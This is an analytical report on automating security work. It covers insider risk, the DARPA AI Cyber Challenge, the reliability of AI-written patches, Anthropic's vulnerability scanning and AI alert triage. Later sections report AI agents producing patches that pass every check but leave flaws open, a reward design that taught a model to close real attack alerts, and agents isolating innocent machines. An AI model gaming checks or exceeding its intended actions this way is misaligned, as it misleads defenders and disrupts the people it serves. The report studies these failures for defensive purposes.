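If each administrator could really reach 15% of systems, automation leaves expected damage unchanged. If all 20 had full rights, as is fairly common in small companies, automation cuts it by about 85%. Official job boundaries are a poor guide to what administrators can reach, because an account with modest rights can often be used to gain greater ones. In 16% of organisations whose permissions Verizon's partners mapped, an attacker who started with a low-level account had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrative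 account or system. A company should therefore map what its administrators could reach before it concludes that automation has reduced or increased expected damage.

Even where the expected damage is equal, the losses differ in kind. Under the original arrangement, a malicious administrator destroys 5% of the systems, and the other 19 administrators can help rebuild them. With three controllers, a single act can destroy every system. The chance of at least one such act in ten years is about 14%.

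The assumption that controllers are as trustworthy as the administrators they replace could be wrong in either direction. A company can vet three people more carefully than 20, but outsiders have more reason to bribe, blackmail or impersonate someone who controls everything. NetClean, which detects illegal and harmful material on work computers, found that roughly 1 in 500 employees had opened extremist, exploitative or similar content on a work computer, which could give a blackmailer leverage. Seniority doesn't guarantee trustworthiness either. Peter Williams, general manager of an American defence contractor, sold his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

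Companies may also undercount their controllers. Anybody who can reset a controller's password, or who administers the cloud account the system runs in, counts as one. So do some of the supplier's staff, if the supplier can change the system remotely, and perhaps people at the AI company that makes the underlying model. Each additional person with full reach adds 0.5 percentage points of expected damage.

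Automation also extends the reach of careless mistakes, which are much more common than malicious acts. A mistyped rule that one administrator would have applied to a few servers can reach every server through the automated system.

### Requiring two controllers to agree

The usual remedy is two-person control, which requires a second person to approve any important change. If the three controllers act independently, the chance that at least two of them turn malicious in the same year is about 3 × 0.005², or 0.0075%. Even if any two malicious controllers always found each other and cooperated, they would do so about once in 13,000 years. Expected damage would be 200 times lower than with three controllers who could each act alone, and about 67 times lower than with the original 20 administrators.

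Independence does nearly all the work in that calculation. Suppose instead that whenever one controller attempts something malicious, there is some chance that a colleague approves it, whether through conspiracy, deception or inattention. Expected damage is then 1.5% multiplied by that chance:

| Chance that a colleague approves | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|
| Only if independently malicious | 0.0075% |
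| 5% | 0.075% |
| 33% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1.5% |

At 5%, the expected damage is ten times the independent figure but still well below that of the 20 administrators. At 33%, the benefit over the original arrangement is gone, and a second controller who approves every third request without reading it would be enough to cause this.

Security staff sometimes conspire with each other. Angelo Martino worked for a company that negotiated with ransomware gangs for their victims. From April 2023, he sold his clients' negotiating positions to the BlackCat gang, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Land O’Lakes Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. He also conspired with Kevin Martin and Ryan Goldberg to attack other companies with BlackCat's ransomware, and they extorted about $1.2 million from one of them. Goldberg worked for a different incident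 response company, but Martin joined Martino's employer after the conspiracy began, so a rule there requiring two people to approve a decision could have paired two of the conspirators.

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a contractor that hosted data for US government agencies. In February 2025 the company fired both in one online meeting, and over the next few hours they deleted about 96 databases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. Requiring one brother to approve the other's commands would not have stopped them. Automatically closing both accounts before the meeting could have helped.

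Sharp, by contrast, seems to have acted alone. If changes to log retention had needed a colleague's approval, he would have had to explain why he wanted one. He might still have succeeded, because a senior developer can make an odd request sound routine, and the breach he was helping to fix would have justified it.

Two-person control also fails if people can get around it. After Snowden, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for entering its data centres and machine rooms. The inspector general's auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, so people inside could reach equipment that the agency's own rules required to be locked. In an automated system, a setting that lets one administrator switch off the approval rule, or an emergency account that bypasses it, creates a similar weakness.

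Approval is too slow for each containment action if the aim is to respond in seconds. It suits changes to the automation itself, such as new instructions, wider permissions and software updates, most of which can wait an hour. A company can measure the protection this gives by occasionally submitting a harmful change, much as it sends staff simulated phishing emails, and counting how often the second controller approves it. The test can detect inattention but not conspiracy, so a real insider's change is likely to be approved more often than the test changes are.

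## How well machines find and fix software flaws

Of the 100 typical breaches in the earlier estimate, 28 began with an exploited flaw. In about eight of those, attackers used the flaw before anyone had disclosed it, so there was no patch to install. Automation can prevent that kind of breach only by finding the flaw before an attacker does. A cyber reasoning system (CRS) is software that tries to find a flaw, prove it is real and write a patch, all without human help.

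In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems attacked and defended programs written for the contest. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and gave the systems access to large language models.

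*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the 2025 final, based on the teams' code and the organisers' database. Its praise of the winning team's system calls for caution because one of the researchers, Taesoo Kim, belongs to that team.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

Suppose a program reads network packets that each begin with the length of their message, and it doesn't check that length. If an attacker sends a packet with a listed length of 5,000 bytes but a message of only 20, the program reads thousands of bytes of its own memory, which may contain passwords.

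A CRS usually starts by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it misbehave. A small test program, the harness, passes each input to the code under test. Another tool, the sanitizer, stops the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't, because the error might otherwise go unnoticed. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and varies it further. In the packet example, the fuzzer only has to change the length field.

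Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer by itself on the contest's planted flaws for up to six hours each. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. Many of the Java flaws needed a well-formed document as input, and random changes to a spreadsheet file, for example, mostly produce something the program rejects at once. Most teams therefore had a language model read the code, work out the input format and write short scripts that generate valid files for the fuzzer to vary.

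Meanwhile, language models read the source code for flaws, other tools search it for known bad patterns, and the system ranks the suspect code they find. This works best when there is little code to read. Of the 22 planted flaws that the contest's systems found and the fuzzer missed, 15 were in challenges where the systems had to check only a recent change.

The system then has to produce a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the suspected flaw every time. Some teams split this task into reaching the suspect line of code and then making it fail. The program may decompress or decode the input before it reaches that line, and a language model can often work out from the code how to allow for this. Every system failed to prove two particular flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, where the input had to pass through encryption or similar calculations that the models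 kept getting wrong.

To write a patch, a model works out the cause from the crash report and the code, then proposes a change. The system rebuilds the program, reruns the input that caused the crash to check that the program no longer crashes, and usually runs the project's own tests. If a step fails, the system sends the error back to the model, which tries again. Two teams also briefly fuzzed some of their patched programs to check whether a slightly different input could still crash them. Team Atlanta, the winner, had eight patching agents of different designs and stopped when any of them succeeded.

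### The 2025 final

Seven systems, chosen from 42 teams, ran for about 143 hours, and the rules barred their makers from intervening. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language model use. To prevent the systems from reproducing memorised fixes, the organisers took real projects and planted new flaws in them by hand, based on old ones. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

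The published percentages differ because DARPA changed the number of planted flaws after the announcement. Carney reported 70 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA has since corrected the number to 63 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and Zhang and colleagues also use 63.

| Result | Carney's slides | Later sources |
|---|---|---|
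| Planted flaws | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 18 | 25 |
| Real flaws patched | 11 | 12 |

The systems patched 43 of the 54 flaws they identified, or 80%. DARPA's article mistakenly gives this figure as 68%, which is the share of all 63 planted flaws that they patched.

The real flaws are those that nobody had planted. In slides, Carney listed six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and noted that more information would follow once the maintainers had been told. Zhang and colleagues list ten in C and 15 in Java. The organisers had probably not finished confirming the findings when they announced the winner. Many of these 25 flaws let an attacker crash a program or exhaust its memory, which is less serious than taking it over.

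The 86% is a rare measurement of recall, the share of existing flaws that a system finds, because the organisers knew where they had planted flaws. However, it pools seven systems, and a company would normally run one. Team Atlanta's system proved at most 43 distinct flaws, which is 68% of the number planted, and its share would be lower if some of the 43 were not planted. The contest was also easier than ordinary work in one respect, because the organisers supplied the harnesses and did not score the five challenges that had none. Someone at the company would have to write harnesses for its own software.

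DARPA's average cost of $152 per task probably includes duplicates, since one system alone produced over 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Carney's slides define the figure as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on an alert, or a bundle that links findings about the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each would buy about 2,400 successes. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply only about 430 correct submissions once duplicates are removed, or roughly $830 each.

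About 100 of the 430 were accurate patches. Dividing the whole cost among only these gives about $3,600 per patch, or about $8,300 for each distinct planted flaw that was patched. DARPA compares its figure with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But bounties pay only for reports, so someone still has to write the patch.

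### Systems that stopped working

The contest's results depended heavily on which systems kept running. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' figures.

| Team | Score | Valid proofs | Patches scored | Accurate patches | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 37 | 83.8% | Failed on every challenge from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 24 | 79.2% | Stopped after the third of seven phases |
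| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 63 | 31.7% | Stopped after the fourth phase |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 60 | 23.3% | Submitted bursts of bad patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100% | Had a configuration fault |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 4 | 75.0% | Had a bug in its patch submission |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 3 | 33.3% | Ran out of resources and crashed |

Team Atlanta built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped submitting. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques, such as ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent, would have finished in the top three.

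Many failures had mundane causes. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 4.9 million lines of code and 47 harnesses of about 455 megabytes each, enough to fill a machine's disk or memory. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes for each patch, and building Wireshark took most of that time. One flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that checked each proof once discarded a valid one.

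An engineer could have fixed most of these problems in an afternoon, and a company would presumably allow it, but somebody has to notice them first. A scanner that has stopped looks the same as one that has found no flaws, because neither reports any. Equifax's traffic inspection device similarly sat inactive for 19 months. A company that runs a CRS without people needs a separate alarm for when the system stops reporting, and it could plant a known flaw every week to check that the system still finds it.

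### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

The accuracy scores in the table are hard to interpret. Shellphish's 100% is based on 11 patches, while Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted about 60 each. The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs, but they counted a correct patch as inaccurate if another patch from the same team already covered the flaw. That probably explains part of Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's low scores. The measure was lenient in other ways. The organisers counted patches that broke the project's functional tests as neutral, and they didn't assess whether a passing patch preserved everything the program was meant to do.

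The scoring rules also made errors cheap. The organisers multiplied each challenge's score by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A team that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points. This encouraged experiments, but the teams had little reason to be as careful as a company whose customers depend on the patch.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues checked directly whether patches were correct. They gave two simpler agents the proofs and crash reports for all 63 planted flaws. The agents were Claude Code, a general programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and MultiRetrieval, a small agent specialised in patching. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but two reviewers found that 20 of the 53 (37.7%) were wrong. For MultiRetrieval,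 26 of the 57 patches that passed (45.6%) were wrong.

The wrong patches fell into five groups:

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | A crafted file sent PDFBox, a library for PDF files, into an endless loop, and the patch merely capped the number of repetitions | The faulty logic remains |
| Incomplete fix | A patch tightened the same library's XML reader but left out one critical security setting | A different file may still get through |
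| Changed behaviour | A patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges | Users get damaged images |
| New bug | A patch to systemd removed an instruction that frees memory | The program leaks memory |
| Missing knowledge | A patch to Wireshark relied on the length that a packet states about itself | An attacker can still lie about the length |

Patches that miss the cause of a flaw or fix only part of it are the most dangerous to a defender, because the ticket is closed while the flaw can still be exploited. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) argues that a patch that only blocks the proof-of-concept exploit and breaks part of a feature is strictly worse than no patch. That seems too strong for an emergency, when blocking the one input attackers are using could give defenders a few more days. But it is right about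 a system that patches and moves on, because nobody will go back to a closed ticket.

Out of every 100 such flaws, Claude Code would produce a passing patch for 84, of which 52 would be right and 32 wrong. That would leave 48 flaws open. A reviewer who rejected the wrong patches would not fix those flaws, but without the review the company would believe that only 16 were open.

But manually reviewing the patches cost nearly 18 times as much as writing them, assuming labor costs $75 an hour. The two agents' language model use cost $341 in total, while the manual checks took two person-weeks, or about $6,000.

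### Newer models and harder tests

Newer models do much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same kind of test. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex, passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a set of real flaws in C and C++ programs, for at most $5 per task. The paper presents this score as a reason to build a harder test. The flaws are public, so the model may have seen the developers' fixes in training. Each task also checks a patch against only one input that triggers the flaw, so a patch can pass by blocking just that input. The two older agents were tested under the same conditions when they produced passing patches that reviewers rejected.

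A test suite without a proof is weaker still. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined 319 AI-written patches and found that 24.8% were fully correct, 51.4% failed on both security and functionality, and 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. A company that ran only its ordinary tests would accept both the correct patches and the working but insecure ones, so 29% of the patches it accepted would leave the flaw in place. Running a proof would catch those. Running several different proofs, or fuzzing the patched program again, should also catch some of the incomplete fixes, and the contest's more accurate systems generally used at least one of these checks.

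*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) adds that a security patch must also avoid weakening the program's other protections, which ordinary tests seldom check. No good figure exists yet for how often the best models of late 2026 write a patch that passes its tests but is wrong. The rate is very likely below 38%, but a company would have to measure it on its own code by having people review a sample of the patches it accepted.

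There is a lot of evidence on how well machines find flaws, but the measurement is weaker. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to secure their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported after a month that these partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a slightly older version.

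*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of the surge in flaws found came from a better model, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the work. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and the clearest gain was fewer false alarms. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic had withheld the details.

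Test scores don't settle how well models find flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that model scores on the CyberGym test rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic calls CyberGym a test of finding flaws, but according to Epoch AI, the model is given a description of the flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. Models now seem very good at this task, which is the proof step of a CRS. Epoch AI found no public test that measures finding flaws in source code and still leaves room for higher scores.

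The curl project is the best-known hard case, because earlier AI scanners had already searched its code. Mythos Preview reported five flaws there. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counts one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms, while Epoch AI counts the bug as a fourth false alarm. The vulnerability was low severity. This suggests that a company's first AI scan of neglected code will find much more than another scan of code that has already been searched.

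### Whether human review is now the slow step

Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software itself, and it publishes what happens to the findings. Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
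| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidate flaws, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Many confirmed flaws have yet to be reported. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received, 3,225 were sent without an outside firm's check, some because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

VulnCheck, a security company that sells data about flaws, interprets the numbers as a failure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, about a third of Anthropic's figure of 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that 217 is the number of findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. The larger number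 is the better measure of repaired software. VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the findings don't matter, because the work is meant to fix flaws before attackers use them.

Its doubts about the 94.2% of reviewed findings that proved valid are better founded. The figure covers only the candidates that firms reviewed, and Anthropic put the seemingly severe ones first, so the rate among the other 31,000 could be quite different. It also counts as valid any duplicates and real bugs that maintainers decline to fix. Maintainers judged the reports less favorably. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those classes. VulnCheck reports that curl rejected 19 of 34 later findings as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity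 and had yet to assess nine.

Those reports came from a new service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as an optional fast track, because manual review takes time. The reports arrive sooner because the maintainers do the review themselves.

Many maintainers are volunteers with little time to spare. The group that handles security reports for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports much of the JavaScript software on the web, stopped work from 17 September to 6 October to rest (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). It still published 34 flaws in September, its highest monthly total. According to KIberblick, curl now accepts reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many arrive. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

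Between early September and early November, the number of candidates rose by 11,813 and the number of patched flaws rose by 208, from 421 to 629. At that pace, maintainers would need a little over three years to fix the 4,458 flaws already reported, even if no more arrived. The real wait should be shorter, because some reports are wrong, some maintainers won't fix flaws they regard as harmless, and fixes often come in late. But the models could increase the number of reports much faster than projects could add maintainers.

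Companies that fix their own code patch flaws much faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used a tool built on another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, compared with fewer than four a day in the open-source programme. It attributes the gap largely to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers. Anthropic sells the tool and did not report how many of the patches were correct, so some of the speed may have come from lighter review.

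Human judgement is therefore the slow step when one organisation finds the flaws and another has to fix them. KIberblick runs a small scanning service that checks every finding and attaches evidence the maintainer can reproduce. It reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The sample is tiny and the figure is self-reported, but a working proof spares the maintainer the slowest part of the job, and machines now write such proofs well. Asking another model to review the patches could shorten the queue further, although it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote them.

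For a company that mainly runs other people's software, writing patches faster removes only part of the delay. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch once reported. The median organisation in Verizon's data then took 43 days to install fixes for flaws that attackers were already using. The two figures come from different sets of flaws, but together they add up to 57 days. If a machine wrote a correct patch in 45 minutes and a maintainer accepted it the same day, about 43 days would remain.

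Automating the installation as well would remove most of those, along with the administrators who test an update before it reaches the factory. These administrators can catch a patch that leaks memory or damages images, but they are much less likely to catch one that leaves the flaw open, because the software works as well as it did before.

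## How well machines triage alerts and contain intrusions

In the earlier estimate, automation could prevent 16 of 100 typical breaches and shorten another 50. To shorten a breach, a system has to pick the real threats out of the day's alerts and then stop them without interrupting the company's own work. Researchers have measured the first ability far more often than the second.

### Microsoft's trial with phishing emails

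The best controlled evidence on triage concerns phishing emails that employees report. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an AI agent that labels each reported email malicious or safe. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw emails in random order, with no sign of the agent. Another 56 saw the emails the agent had flagged first, along with its verdicts and short explanations. The remaining 59 saw the same order but didn't know an agent had chosen it. Each analyst judged 25 emails from screenshots, message text and lists of links, and earned up to $85 for speed and accuracy.

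The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent judged all 93 correctly, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy, since an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails would catch all 11 about 9% of the time. Because the analysts then had no mistakes to find, Bono created some by reversing the agent's verdict on some emails and attaching an explanation written for a similar email. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email with a false "safe" verdict and one safe email with a false "malicious" verdict. The agent therefore appeared to have 80% precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious) and 80% recall, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements.

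| Email and verdict | What the analysts did | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Safe, agent right | Called it safe | 86% | 65% |
| Safe, agent wrong | Wrongly called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | Wrongly called it safe | 46% | 17% |

Analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly labelled "safe", compared with 17% in the control group. The differences in the first and third rows could easily be due to chance, so the "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Analysts seem to have checked the agent's "malicious" verdicts but accepted its "safe" ones without checking.

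The 46% and 17% come from one email per analyst, so neither is precise. The mistakes were also artificial, since the agent had judged those emails correctly. Real mistakes probably fall on harder emails, and unaided analysts would presumably miss more than 17% of those. On the other hand, these analysts knew nothing about the company and couldn't ask a colleague whether it used a particular supplier.

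Bono concludes that companies should let the agent close the emails it calls safe, as the product already does, because analysts who reread them mostly agree with the agent. But the control group caught 83% of the same emails, so the trial supports having a second reader who can't see the agent's verdict at least as well as it supports having no second reader.

Microsoft reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming the agent makes no mistakes. With 80% precision and recall, the factor falls to 5.0, and to 3.1 if 20% of the emails are malicious. About four-fifths of the gain came from analysts not reading the emails the agent labeled safe, and the rest from its verdicts and explanations.

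### What the trial implies for 1,000 emails

About 12% of the emails in Microsoft's sample were malicious, or 119 in every 1,000. An agent with 80% precision and recall would flag 119 emails, 95 of them malicious and 24 safe, and would miss 24 malicious ones. The table applies the trial's rates to these numbers to calculate results for five arrangements, which nobody ran side by side.

| Arrangement | Malicious emails found, of 119 | False alarms | Analyst time |
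|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 94–98 | About 310 | 15.8 hours |
| Agent alone | 95 | 24 | None |
| People check only what the agent flags | 84 | 13 | About 2.8 hours |
| People reread everything and see the verdicts | 97 | About 133 | 14 hours |
| The same, if "safe" verdicts didn't sway them | 104 | About 310 | 14–16 hours |

The first row gives a range because the trial reports an overall recall of 79% for the control group but slightly higher rates for each kind of email. The 310 false alarms arise because the control group called 35% of ordinary safe emails malicious. The 2.8 hours come from the trial's ratio of malicious emails found per minute.

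The agent alone finds about as many malicious emails as people alone, with less than a tenth of the false alarms. When people check what it flags, they remove 11 false alarms but also wrongly clear 11 real threats. This check is worthwhile only if acting on a safe email does more harm than letting a malicious one through. It usually doesn't if the email is moved to a quarantine folder, because an employee can get it back. It might if the sender's account is locked.

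Having analysts reread every email takes 14 hours and finds only two more malicious emails than the agent does alone. Analysts miss seven malicious emails because they trust the agent's "safe" verdicts, but ignoring the verdicts would raise about 180 more false alarms. If different analysts read only the 881 unflagged emails, without seeing any verdict, they would find about 20 of the agent's 24 misses in roughly 14 hours, or 42 minutes for each one, and raise 300 false alarms. Few companies would accept that for emails that at least one employee has already recognised as suspicious, though other employees may have received the same message.

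### Alerts that need an investigation

A phishing email contains much of the evidence needed to judge it, but for most other alerts the analyst has to find the evidence in logs. Agents do much worse when they have to search the logs themselves. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms in a test of 135 alerts, but each alert came with the relevant network traffic.

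*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The agents had only the alert and a tool for searching the logs. The 1,247 alerts came from a recorded four-day attack and the ordinary activity around it, and 225 belonged to the attack. The simplest design, which made at most three searches before deciding, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The more elaborate designs missed between 51% and 70%, although some used over five times as much computing.

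Many of the misses happened because the agent's searches found nothing. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty result can mean that nothing happened, but it can also mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled a machine's name. Asking an agent to review its own conclusion didn't help. In one design, the review changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong.

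Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent investigates, a second looks for flaws in its conclusion and a third decides. The system may close an alert only with positive evidence that it is harmless or after a thorough search. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14% for the other designs. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from noisy scans of a website, and the system missed four of the other five. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first agent alone missed as many attacks as the full team, and the other two agents only reduced false alarms from five to one. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from how the first agent gathered evidence.

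*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a much newer model, Google's Gemini 4, in a simulated company of 200 people. Conventional detection software reduced about 420,000 events a day to 85 alerts, and the model then judged those alerts, cutting false alarms from 33 a day to about three. But it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks the software had detected (31%), and a cheaper Gemini model did so for 44%. A SOC that tracked only the number of closed alerts would count these mistakes as successes.

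Canale then restricted what the model could decide and used better software to prepare the alerts. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it stated at least 90% confidence. In three simulated runs, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached analysts regardless of what the model concluded. The model missed none of the other 25, but in three new runs it missed four of 23.

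The model's stated confidence gives limited protection. Canale measured its accuracy with the Brier score, on which perfect forecasts score 0 and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.18 and 0.25. Smaller models that Canale trained for the task gave 90% confidence for every answer, so the confidence rule never stopped them.

Training on a badly chosen reward can also teach a model to close too many alerts. Canale's reward gave a model 1 point for closing a false alarm, took away 1 for closing an attack, and gave 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it scores 1 − 2p on average and sending it on scores 0.5p. Closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4, so a model maximising this reward would close an alert that has a 39% chance of being an attack. After this training, the model closed 43–86% of alerts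 from attack types it hadn't seen, compared with 36% before. Canale presents the reward as a likely but unproven explanation.

The conventional software mattered more than the model. With the restrictions in place, the whole system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned for and 17% of other types. Neither a model nor an analyst can triage an attack that raises no alert. The simulation also made detection easier by having every system keep complete logs. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's software detected the test attackers only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day.

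Whether such miss rates are acceptable depends on what happens to the alerts now. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, cites a survey of 1,450 security specialists by Vectra AI, which sells detection tools. Their organisations received almost 3,000 alerts a day and left 63% unhandled. If analysts picked the other 37% at random and recognised 82% of the attacks among them, as the control group did with ordinary malicious emails, they would catch about 30% of all attacks. The worst of the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested caught the same share, and the best caught 60%. In practice, analysts open the most alarming alerts first, so this comparison favours the machines. But a company that already reads all its alerts would probably catch fewer attacks if it adopted any of the five.

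Evidence from working SOCs is scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* found that only nine of its 87 core studies used real SOC alerts or a system in operation. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learned to close harmless alerts by imitating analysts and reportedly missed few real threats. A system trained this way also learns the analysts' mistakes, and wrongly closed tickets usually look the same in the records as correctly closed ones.

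At the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, the heaviest users of the AI tool saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket. The estimate relies on analysts' memory of how long tickets used to take, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the tool. In seven of the 108 tickets, the tool labeled an alert malicious and the analyst judged it harmless. Only one of these was a clear error by the tool, which reported malware on a computer because a reference link in the alert mentioned that malware. Most of the others depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation, which two analysts could also disagree about.

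### Recognising a threat and leaving the rest alone

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested whether agents contain the right targets. Each simulated incident began with a phishing email. The attacker then used a stolen password, moved to other machines and tried to send data out. The agent had 15 steps to investigate and respond while the attack continued. It could read logs, emails and alerts, and it could isolate a computer, block a domain or reset an account. Barnes scored the actions the agent carried out, not what it wrote in its report. Four models from late 2025 each handled 40 incidents.

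| Model | Took any containment action | Took at least one wrong one | Share of incidents with a wrong action, when it acted | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (DeepSeek) | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39% |

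All four models identified the true threat when they acted. GPT-5.2 took its first containment action at step four on average, and Sonnet 4.5 waited until about step 11. Sonnet 4.5 did not act in 15 of the 40 incidents, all of which were real attacks, and this is the main reason it looks the most careful. When it acted, it made at least one wrong move about as often as the others. Across all four models, roughly three in ten containment actions were wrong.

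An agent recognises a threat if its targets include the compromised computer, and it shows restraint if it leaves innocent machines and accounts alone. In the invoice example, the right response was to isolate the clerk's computer and block the server abroad. An agent might do both but also isolate a file server the clerk had used that morning and block the real supplier whose name the attacker had borrowed. Its report would still identify the attack correctly. Small error rates add up. If the logs mention ten innocent machines and accounts, and the agent has an independent 10% chance of acting against each, it will take at least one wrong action in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of incidents.

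Restraint also requires information that isn't in the logs. Suppose a machine has probability p of being compromised, that isolating it would prevent a loss L if it is, and that isolating it would cost C if it isn't. Isolation is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (L + C)

If isolating a clerk's laptop by mistake costs $500 and leaving a compromised one connected costs $50,000, the agent should isolate a laptop when the probability that it is compromised exceeds 1%. For a server that runs the factory, where the same two mistakes cost $200,000 and $300,000, it should wait until the probability passes 40%. Logs help an agent estimate that probability, but the factory manager knows what isolating the server by mistake would cost.

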